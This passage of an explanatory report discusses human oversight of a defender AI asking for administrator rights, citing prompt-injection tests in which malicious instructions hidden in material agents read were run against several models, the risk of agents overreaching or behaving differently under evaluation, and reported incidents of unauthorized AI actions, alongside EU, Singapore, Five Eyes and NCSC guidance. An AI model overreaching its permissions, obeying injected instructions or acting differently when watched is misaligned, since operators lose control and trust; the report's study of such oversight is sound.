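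The company can log every command the AI runs with its new rights, which gives reviewers much more detail than they would get about a police search. The five-country guidance warns that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive, and the Norwegian hospitals show that people may not read logs at all. But a company with four large requests a week could review all of them.

The AI's clearest advantage over a human requester is that it is easier to test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios against AI agents, ten times each. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer, so the comparison may be out of date.

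A company could use the same approach to test elevation requests. It could stage an intrusion on a copy of its network, run the defender AI many times and count how often it asks for more than the evidence supports. Ten runs aren't enough, because an AI that overreaches a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of completing all ten without overreaching. If the AI completed 300 runs without overreaching, the company could be fairly confident that the rate in that scenario was below 1%.

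These tests can't cover attacks nobody has thought of. The five-country guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when being evaluated. A good test record is therefore a reason to grant the AI small permissions without human review, but a weaker reason to drop that review for the largest ones.

A prepared officer with access to the logs may do much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. This makes the company's advice that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves more defensible than it may seem. However, nobody has published a catch rate for such officers, so the case for human approval assumes, without measurements, that preparation and access to the logs should help.

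### What governments require and advise

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to "disregard, override or reverse the output", as Bengio and colleagues quote it. Overseers are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

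These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 may not cover the defender AI, because according to Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

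The nonbinding Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. It recommends requiring a human decision depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything beyond limits the user has set. A request to control a thousand machines would need approval under that framework.

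The Consensus also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible if the company measures reliability with tests or audits. But if it uses the share of requests that officers approve, officers who approve requests carelessly will make the AI look reliable, and the AI will gain more freedom.

The guidance from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is more cautious. It advises organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the thousand-machine request. For high-stakes actions, it recommends both human approval and agreement among several agents. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

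Separate guidance for cyber defenders from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) allows a defender AI more autonomy. It describes AI running several planned responses in parallel at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions. It says autonomous actions should be narrow, approved in advance and reversible. The guidance also calls for human approval of "state-changing actions", which could include disconnecting a single computer. A company that took this literally and approved nothing in advance could flood its officers with requests and cause the "oversight fatigue" that the guidance warns about.

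The NCSC published interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, formal guidance will replace it. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants instructions to specify when an agent should stop and ask a person, but warns against relying on instructions alone. During a long task, an agent may lose important constraints when it compresses its record of earlier work. A defensive AI told to ask before deleting anything might no longer have that instruction a few hours later, so the permission system has to enforce it.

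Chismon, writing for the NCSC in September, proposed judging automated defenses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Resetting one employee's password raises little concern on any of these criteria, but administrator rights on a thousand machines raise serious concern on at least the first three. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts.

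The British government is also planning for much more autonomy. Its Cyber Shield project would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.
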